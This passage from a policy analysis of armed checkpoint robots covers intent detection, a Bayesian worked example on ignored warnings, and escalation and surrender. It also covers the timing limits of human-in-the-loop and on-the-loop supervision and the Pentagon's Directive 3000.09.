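No public figure seems to exist for how often URSA mistook innocent people for suspects. DARPA planned a 36-month programme with field tests in the 2021 fiscal year, and by August 2023 Holland Michel was describing the system as one DARPA had already built. DARPA's page, *URSA*, still gives the aim as "rapidly discriminating hostile intent" and lists no results or end date.

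In a related trial in July 2022, the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory tested whether off-the-shelf systems from three companies could detect unknown people near a place of interest and respond to them. It found the technology good enough for limited surveillance and reconnaissance, but detecting unknown people is much easier than judging their intent.

### What an ignored warning is worth

Root said that the companies building URSA "just want a number". This example calculates one for the car at the checkpoint, using invented rates. Suppose that one car in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of hostile cars and 1 per cent of innocent ones. Even with a detector this accurate, about 99 per cent of the flagged cars would be innocent, because innocent cars vastly outnumber hostile ones.

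Suppose next that 95 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of innocent drivers ignore a first warning, and that 90 per cent of the remaining attackers ignore a second. If the two warnings are independent, meaning that a driver who missed the first is no more likely than anyone else to miss the second, 10 per cent of the remaining innocent drivers ignore the second. But a driver who missed the first because of bad eyesight or a phone call may well miss the second too. The last row of the table assumes that 60 per cent of the remaining innocent drivers do. The figures are for a million cars.

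| Cars that have | Hostile | Innocent | Chance that such a car is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| approached the checkpoint | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| set off the detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| also ignored the first warning | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| also ignored the second, if independent | 85 | 50 | 63% |
| also ignored the second, if 60% of innocent drivers miss it again | 85 | 300 | 22% |

For each piece of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the existing odds that the car is hostile by the share of attackers who would behave that way, divided by the share of innocent drivers who would. After the first warning, the odds are about 1 to 5.3. If the driver also fails to respond to an independent second warning, as 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of innocent drivers would, the odds are multiplied by 9. That makes them 9 to 5.3, or a 63 per cent probability. If 60 per cent of innocent drivers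 who missed the first warning would also miss the second, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5, and the probability is 22 per cent.

Software that assumed independence would report 63 per cent in both cases. If the robot shot at every car that ignored both warnings, it would hit 85 attackers in each case, along with 50 innocent cars in the first and 300 in the second. In the extreme case, every innocent driver who missed the first warning also misses the second. The chance that a car is hostile then drops slightly, from 16 per cent to 14 per cent, because a few attackers have turned back and no innocent drivers have.

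Even the 16 per cent may be too high. It is based on the assumption that innocent drivers who set off the detector respond to warnings as well as anyone else. If the detector reacts to speed, it will tend to pick out drivers who are late, distracted or drunk, and they are more likely to miss a warning. An attacker who knows how the system works can also look innocent by braking at the first warning.

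The probability that a car is hostile also depends heavily on how rare attackers are, which nobody at the checkpoint knows. If one car in 1,000 is hostile, a car that ignores two warnings has a 94 per cent chance of being hostile if the ignored warnings are independent evidence, and 74 per cent if they are not. If one car in 100,000 is hostile, the figures fall to 14 and 3 per cent. A guard whose friend died in a bombing yesterday will probably guess a higher rate of attackers than one who has had a quiet month. With software, someone has to enter a rate, or the program has to estimate one from past attacks.

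A further warning is therefore useful only if it gives a driver who missed the last one a fresh chance to notice, understand and obey. A voice warning followed by a light partly does this, because a driver who cannot hear the voice, or cannot see the light well without his glasses, may still notice the other. But the two begin only five seconds apart, so a driver absorbed in a phone call may miss both. A second light would help even less. At Hurricane Point, the driver kept going after hand signals and then after shots into the grille. If he never understood the signals, his failure to stop after each warning was not two separate signs of hostility.

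Some drivers without hostile intent would not stop however many warnings they received. A driver whose brakes have failed may understand every warning but be unable to stop, and a father with a dying child may decide to take the risk. More warnings only make them look more hostile. To recognise brake failure, the robot would need other evidence, such as brake lights that come on while the car fails to slow, or a swerve away from the barrier.

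### Human and machine judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) argues for leaving the decision to a person. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers.

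Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers weigh the context and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned: "AI computes; it does not judge." He sees this as a structural limit that more data and computing power will not remove.

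Ramos's own story complicates his argument, because a skilled human with good support misjudged the context. The error may resemble the problem of the second warning. If the snipers and gunners had heard that the enemy was close, they would have been more inclined to see an enemy, and their reports would have added less evidence to the intercepts than they seemed to. Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. His example therefore supports using machines to check human judgement at least as well as it supports keeping them out of the decision. It does not establish that the limit is permanent, which is a much stronger claim than that today's systems cannot interpret what is happening on a street.

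Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers often do neither, and a 2013 Pentagon analysis quoted by the Harvard clinic found that the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan was troops mistaking civilians for the enemy, often because they misread the civilians' intent. In a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) disputes that autonomous weapons will target with unprecedented accuracy and argues that the comparison between humans and machines is itself flawed.

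Both may be right, because the evidence that soldiers misjudge intent is strong but does not show that a machine would do better. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same approaching drivers and count the mistakes of each. At the hypothetical rate of one attacker in 10,000, researchers would have to watch a million cars to see about a hundred attacks. They could hire actors instead, but actors know they are in a test, so their behaviour would not show how often a frightened driver misses a light. Tests of surrender have the same problem, since actors can raise their hands on cue more neatly than someone who is wounded or terrified.

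Until someone runs such a comparison, it makes sense to give machines the parts of the job that people can check. CNA, an American research organisation, finds that AI can help militaries address recurring patterns of civilian harm. At a checkpoint, a radar may detect that a car has begun to brake before a guard sees it, and a camera may pick out children in the back seat. Both are facts in Scharre's sense, and people can discover a mistake about either afterwards. A report that the driver is "63 per cent hostile" depends on guesses about attackers, innocent drivers and whether the warnings were independent, even though it looks equally factual.

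People have to make those guesses before the car appears. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do once the weapon is active. For the checkpoint, that would include estimating how common attackers are and deciding which warnings a local driver would understand and how high the robot's confidence must be before it requests permission to fire. Commanders can spend days on those questions and consult people who know the road, while the supervisor has only a few seconds to look at one car.

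## How robots change the pressure to escalate or hold back

A guard who waits to learn more about a speeding car risks being killed if the driver is hostile. A robot in his place could wait without that risk, and Arkin and others have argued that armed robots could therefore use force more sparingly than soldiers do. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019), in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, a study for the Dutch defence ministry, describe a "fierce debate" over whether military robots aid or undermine respect for human dignity. One of the stronger arguments in the robots' favour is that they could spare people whom a frightened soldier would have shot.

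### The argument for restraint

The argument has four premises:

1. Guards shoot innocent drivers largely because they cannot wait to find out more without endangering themselves.
2. Nobody dies when a car hits a robot, so a robot can wait longer, move closer and let the other side use force first.
3. The extra time and the closer view reveal that many suspicious drivers are harmless.
4. Commanders will write rules that use this freedom, and will accept the loss of some robots.

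If all four are true, fewer innocent drivers die and the soldiers are no less safe. Letting the other side strike first is especially valuable because a robot that can wait for a hostile act does not have to estimate hostile intent. A car bomber's first hostile act may be the explosion itself, but if the bomb goes off beside a robot well ahead of the barrier, the soldiers may lose only the robot.

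Suppose the guards post a robot 300 metres up the road, and the robot can see as far as they can. When the robot detects the car, the car is 670 metres from the guards and needs 27 seconds to reach them instead of 15. Those 12 extra seconds double the time for warnings before the car crosses the 80-metre line, where deadly force becomes possible. But the guards gain this time only if they are willing to let the car reach the robot.

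| Arrangement | Distance from first sight to what the guards defend | Time to arrive | Time for warnings before the last 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 370 m | 15 s | 12 s |
| Robot 300 m ahead, which the guards will sacrifice | 670 m | 27 s | 24 s |
| Robot 300 m ahead, which they defend like a soldier | 370 m | 15 s | 12 s |

If an expendable robot is stationed ahead of the soldiers, a driver who realises only as he passes it that he has to stop will come to rest 220 metres from them. The robot can also space out its warnings. If it hailed the driver when the car first came into view and shone a light as the car reached it, the two warnings would be 15 seconds apart, so a driver who was looking at his phone during the hail would have a better chance of seeing the light.

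Moving closer is less useful against a fast car. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) used as its model a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1.7 metres a second, which would cover about 20 metres in those 12 seconds. A robot this slow has to be in position before the car appears. It could do more once a car has stopped, for example by driving up to the window and checking for wounded people, which the patrol in the Army file from Iraq did not do.

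### When the robot is worth protecting

The fourth premise is the weakest, because commanders have reasons to defend a robot. Some robots are expensive. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) puts the price of an American Predator drone at just over $4 million and a larger Navy drone at $130 million. He expects repeated attacks on drones to provoke harsher responses, and sooner in countries with few drones. A platoon with only one robot is in a similar position. Even a cheap robot matters to the guards if it gives them their early warning, since without it they are back to 15 seconds.

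People may also be close to the robot. If a mechanic is repairing it or an interpreter is using its loudspeaker, the guards have to defend the forward position as they would the barrier. If cars stop at the robot for inspection, a queue forms, and a bomb that would have killed soldiers at the barrier kills waiting civilians instead. The engagement rules therefore need a separate setting for when anyone is near the robot, and the robot must be able to detect people reliably.

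The argument also compares one robot with one soldier in the same place, but an army may put robots where it would not have put soldiers. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, describe a platoon clearing several three-storey buildings. Normally it leaves a squad behind in each one, which soon uses up the platoon. Instead it could leave three to five small robots and five to ten fixed sensors in each building and move on at full strength. The soldier in charge of the robots would probably be fighting elsewhere and could give them only limited attention.

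By letting an army guard more places, robots could multiply the encounters between civilians and armed guards. Suppose that soldiers wrongly shoot one person in every 1,000 encounters and robots only one in every 2,000. If robots let the army guard three times as many places, with the same number of encounters at each, wrongful shootings rise by half, even though robots show more restraint in each encounter.

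### Whether an attack on a robot justifies deadly force

A driver might ram a checkpoint robot, or a man on foot might smash its camera with a hammer. Under American rules, force used to impede the mission of US forces is a hostile act, so wrecking the robot could count as one even if no US personnel are nearby. How much force the guards may use in response depends on what they are defending.

Defending people is the clearest justification for using force. A car that rams the robot and keeps going is 12 seconds from the soldiers, and the collision is usually better evidence of intent than a missed warning. It is not proof, because a driver whose brakes have failed may hit a robot standing in the road. If the car stops at the wreck, the danger to the soldiers may already be over.

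Defence of the unit covers equipment that soldiers rely on to stay alive. Someone who shoots out the robot's camera may be preparing to attack the barrier, and the guards would not have to wait for the attack to begin. A teenager who breaks the camera with a stone does the same damage, but this is much weaker evidence that an attack is coming.

Defending property alone is the weakest justification for force. A police officer who follows the UN principles for law enforcement may not shoot someone just to protect a robot. A weapon on the robot would complicate this, but most military robots carry none. According to Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 30 per cent of the roughly 500 robotic and autonomous systems known to be in operation in 2019 were for the use of force.

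Anyone who steals an armed robot also steals a gun. The Pentagon's standing rules for troops who guard bases at home allow deadly force to prevent the theft of weapons and other property that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Arming the forward robot can therefore give the guards a reason to kill to protect it, which they would not have if it carried only a loudspeaker.

American rules permit restraint here but don't require it, so a commander who wants the extra 12 seconds has to order it in writing. The order could say that damage to the robot justifies deadly force only if people are also in danger. It should apply to the robot's own gun as well as to the soldiers' rifles. But people may attack robots more often once they learn that nobody will shoot them for it. Lin-Greenberg reports that a separate wargame of his showed this effect between states. Players were more willing to shoot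 down a drone if they expected no retaliation.

### Whether people obey a robot

The extra time helps only if drivers understand the robot's warnings and obey them. Researchers have paid more attention to whether the public trusts guard robots. A team that included researchers from the US Air Force Research Laboratory showed 200 people recruited online a two-minute video of a robot at a checkpoint, with actors as the visitors (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019, *Trusting Robocop*). The robot admits two men with valid badges but refuses a third, who looks confused and comes closer. It gives him a final warning, but he steps forward again to rescan his badge, and the robot dazzles him with a strobe light.

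On a seven-point scale, men rated the robot 4.3 for ability but only 2.6 for benevolence, and women rated it 4.7 and 3.1. On a five-point scale, viewers were more willing to see such a robot at a military installation (3.5) than on a college campus (2.6) or at home (2.0). The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. He seems to have thought that the scanner had misread his badge. A human guard could have asked him what he wanted, but the robot's rules counted his approach as defiance.

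Related work has examined only trust. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, 316 people watched a similar video and rated the robot. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent as Predictors*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) varied a security robot's decision authority and benevolence in a study of 340 participants. But a driver can distrust a robot and still stop for it, so trust ratings do not predict how many drivers would stop.

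A three-year project for the US Air Force came closer to measuring obedience. *Robot Peacekeepers*, from the Pentagon information centre HDIAC, describes how participants walked through a virtual market and bought items from 18 sellers while robots armed with a taser or pepper spray demanded that they hand over personal belongings. The first year had 153 participants from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and the later years had 140 from the same countries except Israel. Americans and Chinese generally complied most often.

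The findings on how quickly people decided matter more for a checkpoint. Most participants took longer to decide when the robot had a lethal weapon in reserve, patrolled offensively or looked more like a machine than a person. They also took longer when it appealed to their emotions or gave analytical reasons. The car gets nearly 25 metres closer for every second the driver hesitates, so a short order from a less threatening robot may stop the driver sooner. The experiment is only a rough guide, however, because giving up a virtual possession is very different from braking in front of a gun.

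Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether people accept a robot's authority. In one that McClurg reviews, people obeyed a robot security guard more readily when they saw it as more human-like, but in several others a human-like appearance made no significant difference. In another, people were less willing to comply when a robot administered punishment. Real urgency may matter more than these factors. In a staged emergency in a smoke-filled room, people trusted a robot that had already made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers thought time pressure might have turned the robot into an "authority figure". In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

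McClurg's experiment tested whether a robot can hinder someone determined to attack. In virtual reality, 150 men played a school shooter for five minutes, most of them facing robots designed to interfere. Adding a siren and flashing lights to a robot that cut across the shooter's path made no significant difference to the number of victims, but adding smoke as well did. The robot with siren, lights and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent compared with having no robot.

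The students and staff who took part knew that nobody could be hurt, but the result fits the logic of escalation. An attacker who already knows he is unwelcome learns nothing from a siren, whereas smoke or an obstacle slows everyone down, whatever their intentions. A robot that blocks the road can therefore delay a driver without having to assess his intentions, although smoke in front of a fast car could cause a crash. In the pilot tests, participants rarely noticed a robot that followed five metres away instead of getting in the way, even with its lights and siren on.

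### Surrendering to a robot

Surrender is the hardest case for de-escalation, because the person may have been a lawful target a second earlier. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It gives the same protection to a fighter too badly wounded to defend himself, who may be unable to signal. Captors must release a prisoner if unusual combat conditions prevent them from moving him to the rear. An army therefore cannot justify killing a man who has surrendered by saying that its drone could not hold him.

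Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian machines. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, one man gestured to a drone overhead that he wanted to give up, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots, though this account comes from one side in the war. In both cases people watched through the cameras and chose to stop attacking, so the cases show that soldiers will surrender through a machine, but not that software could recognise a surrender by itself.

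To accept a surrender, software would first have to recognise raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle, even in smoke or poor light. It would then have to signal to the man that it had recognised his surrender, because someone who gets no answer may panic and run, and could lose his protection by running. Every other weapon in the area would need the same information, since a second drone may arrive after he has lowered his hands. The robot would also have to lead him to a safe place and watch him until people could search him.

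The rule that returns the robot to its previous, higher level of escalation when a braking car speeds up would be dangerous if applied to prisoners. A prisoner who stumbles or lowers his arms from fatigue has not resumed fighting, and he should stay protected until there is clear evidence of a hostile act or an attempt to escape. A person should judge any ambiguous movement.

Soldiers fear false surrenders because a man with his hands up may be hiding a grenade. Sending a robot to approach him first reduces the danger, because if he is pretending, he destroys a machine instead of killing a soldier. Only robots that can wait offer this advantage. Many of the drones in Ukraine are flying bombs with small batteries, so they cannot guard anyone. Such a drone can only turn away from a man who surrenders, and its operator then loses the drone and gains nothing.

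### The drone that Iran shot down

The loss of a robot can also affect wider escalation. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone operated by the US Navy. The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a war because the aircraft was a drone. President Donald Trump gave a similar reason: "We had nobody in the drone." He said a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

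Trump wrote the next day that he had called off air strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due. A general had told him that about 150 people would die, and he thought that disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

The incident is weaker evidence for restraint than it first appears. By Trump's own account, the United States came within minutes of bombing Iran over a drone, and he changed his mind when he heard how many Iranians would die. A lower estimate might not have stopped him. Lin-Greenberg offers a closer comparison from 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. However, the jet differed from the drone in other ways besides having a crew.

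### Wargames on wider escalation

To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

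None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft and its crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to choose strikes, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. In their discussions, members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off."

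In a follow-up survey, 158 US military officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited air strike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and one planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights, which would have put people back in danger.

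*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by the American research organisation RAND, reached a more worrying result. In the wargame it draws on, players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The report also suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those of de-escalation. Examples of such signals are a car braking and a man raising his hands.

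The two results are compatible because the games examined different features of robots. Lin-Greenberg removed the crew but left the decision to people, who had half an hour to discuss a loss that had already happened. No opposing team could respond, so a spiral of escalation could not develop. RAND's game involved machines that could act faster than people could intervene. A checkpoint robot has both features. The guards have a reason to wait because the robot has no crew, but if it may fire without approval, it can do so before they have decided. The evidence is also uneven. Lin-Greenberg compared matched games and added a survey, whereas RAND's evidence comes from a single wargame, which can show that something might happen but not how often.

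Lin-Greenberg has since developed his argument in a book, *The Remote Revolution*. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" because states can attack each other's machines without starting a larger fight. But Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave, adds that drones create a moral hazard. Leaders who risk no lives may start more confrontations, even if each one tends to be less intense. The platoon that can guard three times as many buildings presents the same problem.

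Other games have looked beyond the loss of a single aircraft. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomised crisis simulations in early 2023 and found that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. CNAS and the Hoover Institution later ran a game about uncrewed ships and aircraft in a future South China Sea crisis. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such systems even if China refuses or cheats. A rule that keeps a drone from colliding with another vessel reduces the risk of an accident even if the other side doesn't have the same rule.

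More recent games have used AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found considerable agreement between them but also significant differences, and advised caution about handing decisions to the models. In September 2026, an article in War on the Rocks suggested that whether AI players escalate depends on the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. Its evidence is three cases with a few runs each, which its authors acknowledge is not enough to settle the question. If they are right, an instruction to protect the robot above all else could undo the restraint that is possible when the robot is expendable, whichever model controls it.

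## Human in the loop and human on the loop

A robot that reports a speeding car to its supervisor may get no answer, because the supervisor is undecided, busy with another robot or looking away. If the human is in the loop, the robot then holds its fire, and the guards may die if the driver is hostile. If the human is on the loop, the robot shoots and may kill a driver who is not hostile. The supervisor may have the same screen, training and information in both modes, but the modes differ in who bears the risk when the supervisor does not answer.

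Before anyone switches the robot on, the commander chooses where it will stand, when it will work and what kinds of target it may engage. These choices limit whom the robot can harm in either mode, but the commander makes them without knowing about any particular car. However carefully made, they do not put a human in the loop or on it. The CAPTOR mine, for example, had no supervisor once its crew had laid it, so the choice of waters was the last human decision before it attacked.

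Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, draw a related distinction between direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, and indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform. Having a human in the loop and having a human on the loop are both forms of direct control, and they are useful only if the supervisor has time to use them.

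### The time a supervisor needs

Suppose a radio message takes half a second to reach the supervisor and the reply takes another half second. The supervisor needs one second to notice the alarm, three to judge it and half a second to press a button. These delays are invented, and real ones would vary with the equipment and the person.

| Step | Time | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link, both ways | 1 s | 24.6 m |
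| Noticing the alarm | 1 s | 24.6 m |
| Judging | 3 s | 73.8 m |
| Acting | 0.5 s | 12.3 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 135.3 m |

The robot must request approval for deadly force when the car is about 215 metres away for approval to arrive by the time the car reaches the 80-metre line. Under the checkpoint rules, the warning light comes on at 250 metres, so it has been on for 1.4 seconds by then, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The robot therefore has to make this request before the driver could have responded to the light, and 65 metres before the warning shot.

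A supervisor who keeps watching the car while deciding may still learn too late that it is braking. If the warning shot goes off at 150 metres and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds later, the picture of the braking car reaches the supervisor almost 4.7 seconds after the request. The supervisor finished judging at 4.5 seconds and is already pressing the button. The driver survives only because the robot checks the car's speed again before it fires, which doesn't require the radio. Human approval therefore cannot replace the robot's own test for braking.

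The warning shot also needs approval. By the same arithmetic, the robot has to request it at 285 metres, before the light has come on. The request for deadly force then arrives while the supervisor is still judging the request for the warning shot, so one robot facing one car is enough to overload a supervisor. If the supervisor deals with the requests in turn, the approval for deadly force reaches the robot when the car is 39 metres away, 1.6 seconds from the barrier.

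Faster equipment would not solve the problem. To give the driver two seconds to respond to the warning shot before the request for deadly force, the whole exchange with the supervisor would have to take about 0.8 seconds. The supervisor needs longer than that just to notice the alarm.

Placing an expendable robot 300 metres up the road helps much more, because the request at 215 metres then comes 18.5 seconds after first sight of the car instead of 6.3. Slowing the traffic also helps. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers only 74 metres in 5.5 seconds, so the request can wait until 154 metres, 16 seconds after first sight. Concrete blocks that force drivers to slow down may therefore improve human control more than a better radio would.

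A supervisor on the loop needs just as much time. Suppose the robot announces at 150 metres that it will fire at 80 metres. The supervisor has 2.8 seconds, so an order to stop that takes 5.5 seconds arrives too late. The radio link, noticing the alarm and pressing the button leave about a third of a second for judgement. That is just enough time to stop the robot, but only if the supervisor presses the button at every alarm without thinking or looking at the car first.

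To give the supervisor a usable veto, the robot must make its announcement at 215 metres, the same distance at which it would have to ask for approval. Putting the human on the loop changes only what the robot does when time runs out, not how much time the supervisor needs to judge.

### Different modes on different rungs

A single robot can operate in both modes. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into at least four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can have its own degree of autonomy. Their example is a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets by itself with motion detectors but leaves the trigger to a person. The checkpoint rules divide the work by rung of escalation rather than by function.

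| Action | Suitable mode | If the supervisor says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and signs | On the loop | Robot hails the driver |
| Warning light | On the loop | Robot turns on the light |
| Warning munition (flash and bang) | On the loop, if nobody is close to the burst | Robot fires it |
| Warning shot with a bullet | In the loop | Robot does not fire |
| Disabling or deadly force | In the loop | Robot holds its fire |
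| Stepping down | No approval needed | Robot steps down |

The choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop depends mainly on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A robot that wrongly hails a commuter annoys or frightens him, and may make him look more suspicious, but the supervisor can switch the loudspeaker off. Requiring approval for each hail would take 5.5 of the 12 seconds available for warnings and occupy the supervisor with trivial requests.

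The warning shot is the hardest step to assign to either mode of supervision. Approval takes so long that the robot has to request it before trying the light, which is a reason to let the robot fire without approval. But a bullet can hit someone further down the road, and a driver may mistake the shot for an attack and speed up. A flash-bang munition avoids the risk of a stray bullet, so the robot could fire it with a human on the loop. The supervisor would then have to judge only the request for deadly force.

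The argument for a human on the loop when force is deadly is that guards may die if the robot waits for a supervisor who doesn't respond. At the invented rates used earlier for hostile and innocent drivers, 385 cars in a million set off the detector and ignore two warnings, if innocent drivers who miss one warning tend to miss the next. Of these drivers, 300 are innocent, so a robot that fired whenever its supervisor was silent would be wrong nearly four times in five. It might still save lives overall, because a bomb can kill many people. If every shooting killed one person and stopped any attack, it would do so once the average attack would have killed more than about 3.5 people.

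Whatever the casualty figures, the guards still have their rifles and the right to defend themselves. If the robot holds its fire, they are no worse off than they would be without it, and they may see something the supervisor cannot. This argument is weaker if the commander has sent most of the guards away because of the robot, but then fewer people are in danger at the barrier.

A human on the loop suits missile defence because an incoming missile carries no people and a raid may bring too many missiles for a person to approve each shot. These reasons do not apply when the possible target is a car carrying a family.

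### How many robots one person can supervise

Armies hope that one soldier will be able to supervise several robots. Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and each intervention takes 15 seconds. While one robot works alone, the supervisor has time for four others, so one person can manage five. Researchers who study human-robot interaction call this number fan-out:

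robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

With 60 and 15 seconds, the limit is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 robots. The platoon described earlier, which leaves three to five small robots in each building it clears, would exceed this limit by its second building, even if the soldier in charge had nothing else to do.

Five is also an upper limit, because five interventions of 15 seconds fill the 75-second cycle. If one takes longer than planned, the next robot has to wait. That does little harm if the robot is stuck at a kerb, but it can be dangerous if a car is approaching.

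Suppose two robots at different checkpoints ask for approval at the same moment, each with a car 215 metres away. The supervisor answers the first after 5.5 seconds, then turns to the second and answers it about 10 seconds after the request. The car needs less than nine seconds to reach the barrier. With a human in the loop, the second robot holds its fire throughout, whereas with a human on the loop it fires when the car reaches the 80-metre line, before the supervisor has looked at the case.

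If alarms came at random, they would rarely overlap. With five robots that each make one urgent request an hour, the chance that a given request falls within 4.5 seconds of another is about one in a hundred. But alarms often have a common cause. An explosion in the town may send drivers speeding towards several checkpoints at once, and a dust storm may hide every warning light. An attacker can also create an overlap by sending a fast but harmless car to one checkpoint and a bomb to another.

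The formula is therefore useful for routine work such as moving robots or checking their batteries. For deadly force, the commander has to plan for the worst few seconds, when one person can judge only one car. A supervisor could still watch five robots if someone else were ready to handle a second alarm, or if any robot whose supervisor was busy immediately signaled to the guards that it would not fire.

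### When the radio link fails

With a human on the loop, a robot fires unless its supervisor stops it. If the radio link breaks, the robot may be unable to distinguish the lost link from a supervisor who has not objected, so it fires although nobody could have stopped it. A failed antenna can therefore leave a weapon unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should be.

Engineers can prevent this by having the supervisor's station send a short signal several times a second. When the signals stop, the robot can switch the higher rungs to a mode in which nothing happens without approval. However, if the robot waits a full second before treating the link as dead, the car comes another 25 metres closer. The link may also fail in only one direction, so that the supervisor sees the video but the order to stop never reaches the robot. The stop button should therefore show whether the robot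 has received the order, so that the supervisor knows when to shout to the guards instead.

Approvals received before the link fails also need a rule. Suppose the supervisor approves deadly force while the car is still 120 metres away, and the link then fails. If the approval stands, the supervisor cannot withdraw it when a child appears in the back window. If it lapses, anyone with a jammer can cancel it. Letting it lapse seems better at a checkpoint with guards, who can still shoot if they have to.

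The strongest military argument against holding fire by default is that it rewards jamming, because an attacker who can jam the radio can disarm every robot that needs approval to fire. Letting robots fire unless a human stops them also rewards jamming, since an enemy who wants them to kill civilians could block the order to stop. A cable to the barrier would remove much of the problem for a stationary robot, but not for one that moves.

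The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, does not settle which default to use when the link fails. It counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires an acceptably low risk of unintended engagements, but adds that this does not mean removing all risk "by never engaging targets". It also requires a weapon to end an engagement it cannot complete as intended, unless it gets further input. That rule does not clearly cover a robot that was working within its limits when the link failed, because its operators may have intended it to carry on alone.

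### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the January 2023 version "revises, but does not radically change" the original. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and neither its rules nor its glossary mentions a human in or on the loop.

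The directive's definitions nonetheless come close to the two modes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches a human in the loop. The machine may still find the target, recommend it and time the shot. If the supervisor approves fire on a particular car at 215 metres and the robot fires at 80 metres, the robot is semi-autonomous.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This puts a human on the loop, but the deadline for intervening is too loose for a checkpoint. In a missile raid, an operator who notices an error after two wasted interceptors can still prevent most of the damage. At a checkpoint, the first shot may do all the damage. The definition therefore covers a checkpoint robot only if the supervisor can stop that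 shot, or if the Pentagon considers one driver's death an acceptable level of damage.

The directive also permits autonomous weapons that no operator supervises after activation. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, but only when they target materiel (equipment). A robot that fired at drivers with a human on the loop would therefore need the senior review. The makers of a robot that fired only at engines might argue that it was attacking equipment, but at Hurricane Point the bullets aimed at the grille probably hit the children on the floor.

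The directive also covers non-lethal force, so a robot that dazzled drivers without human approval would seem to need the review. The directive does not cover an unarmed robot with a loudspeaker, the most common kind of checkpoint robot, so that robot would not need the review even if its warnings led the guards to shoot.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA.

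In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the US delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons explained why American officials write "judgment" instead of "control". It argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any, and added that automation can itself carry out human judgment.

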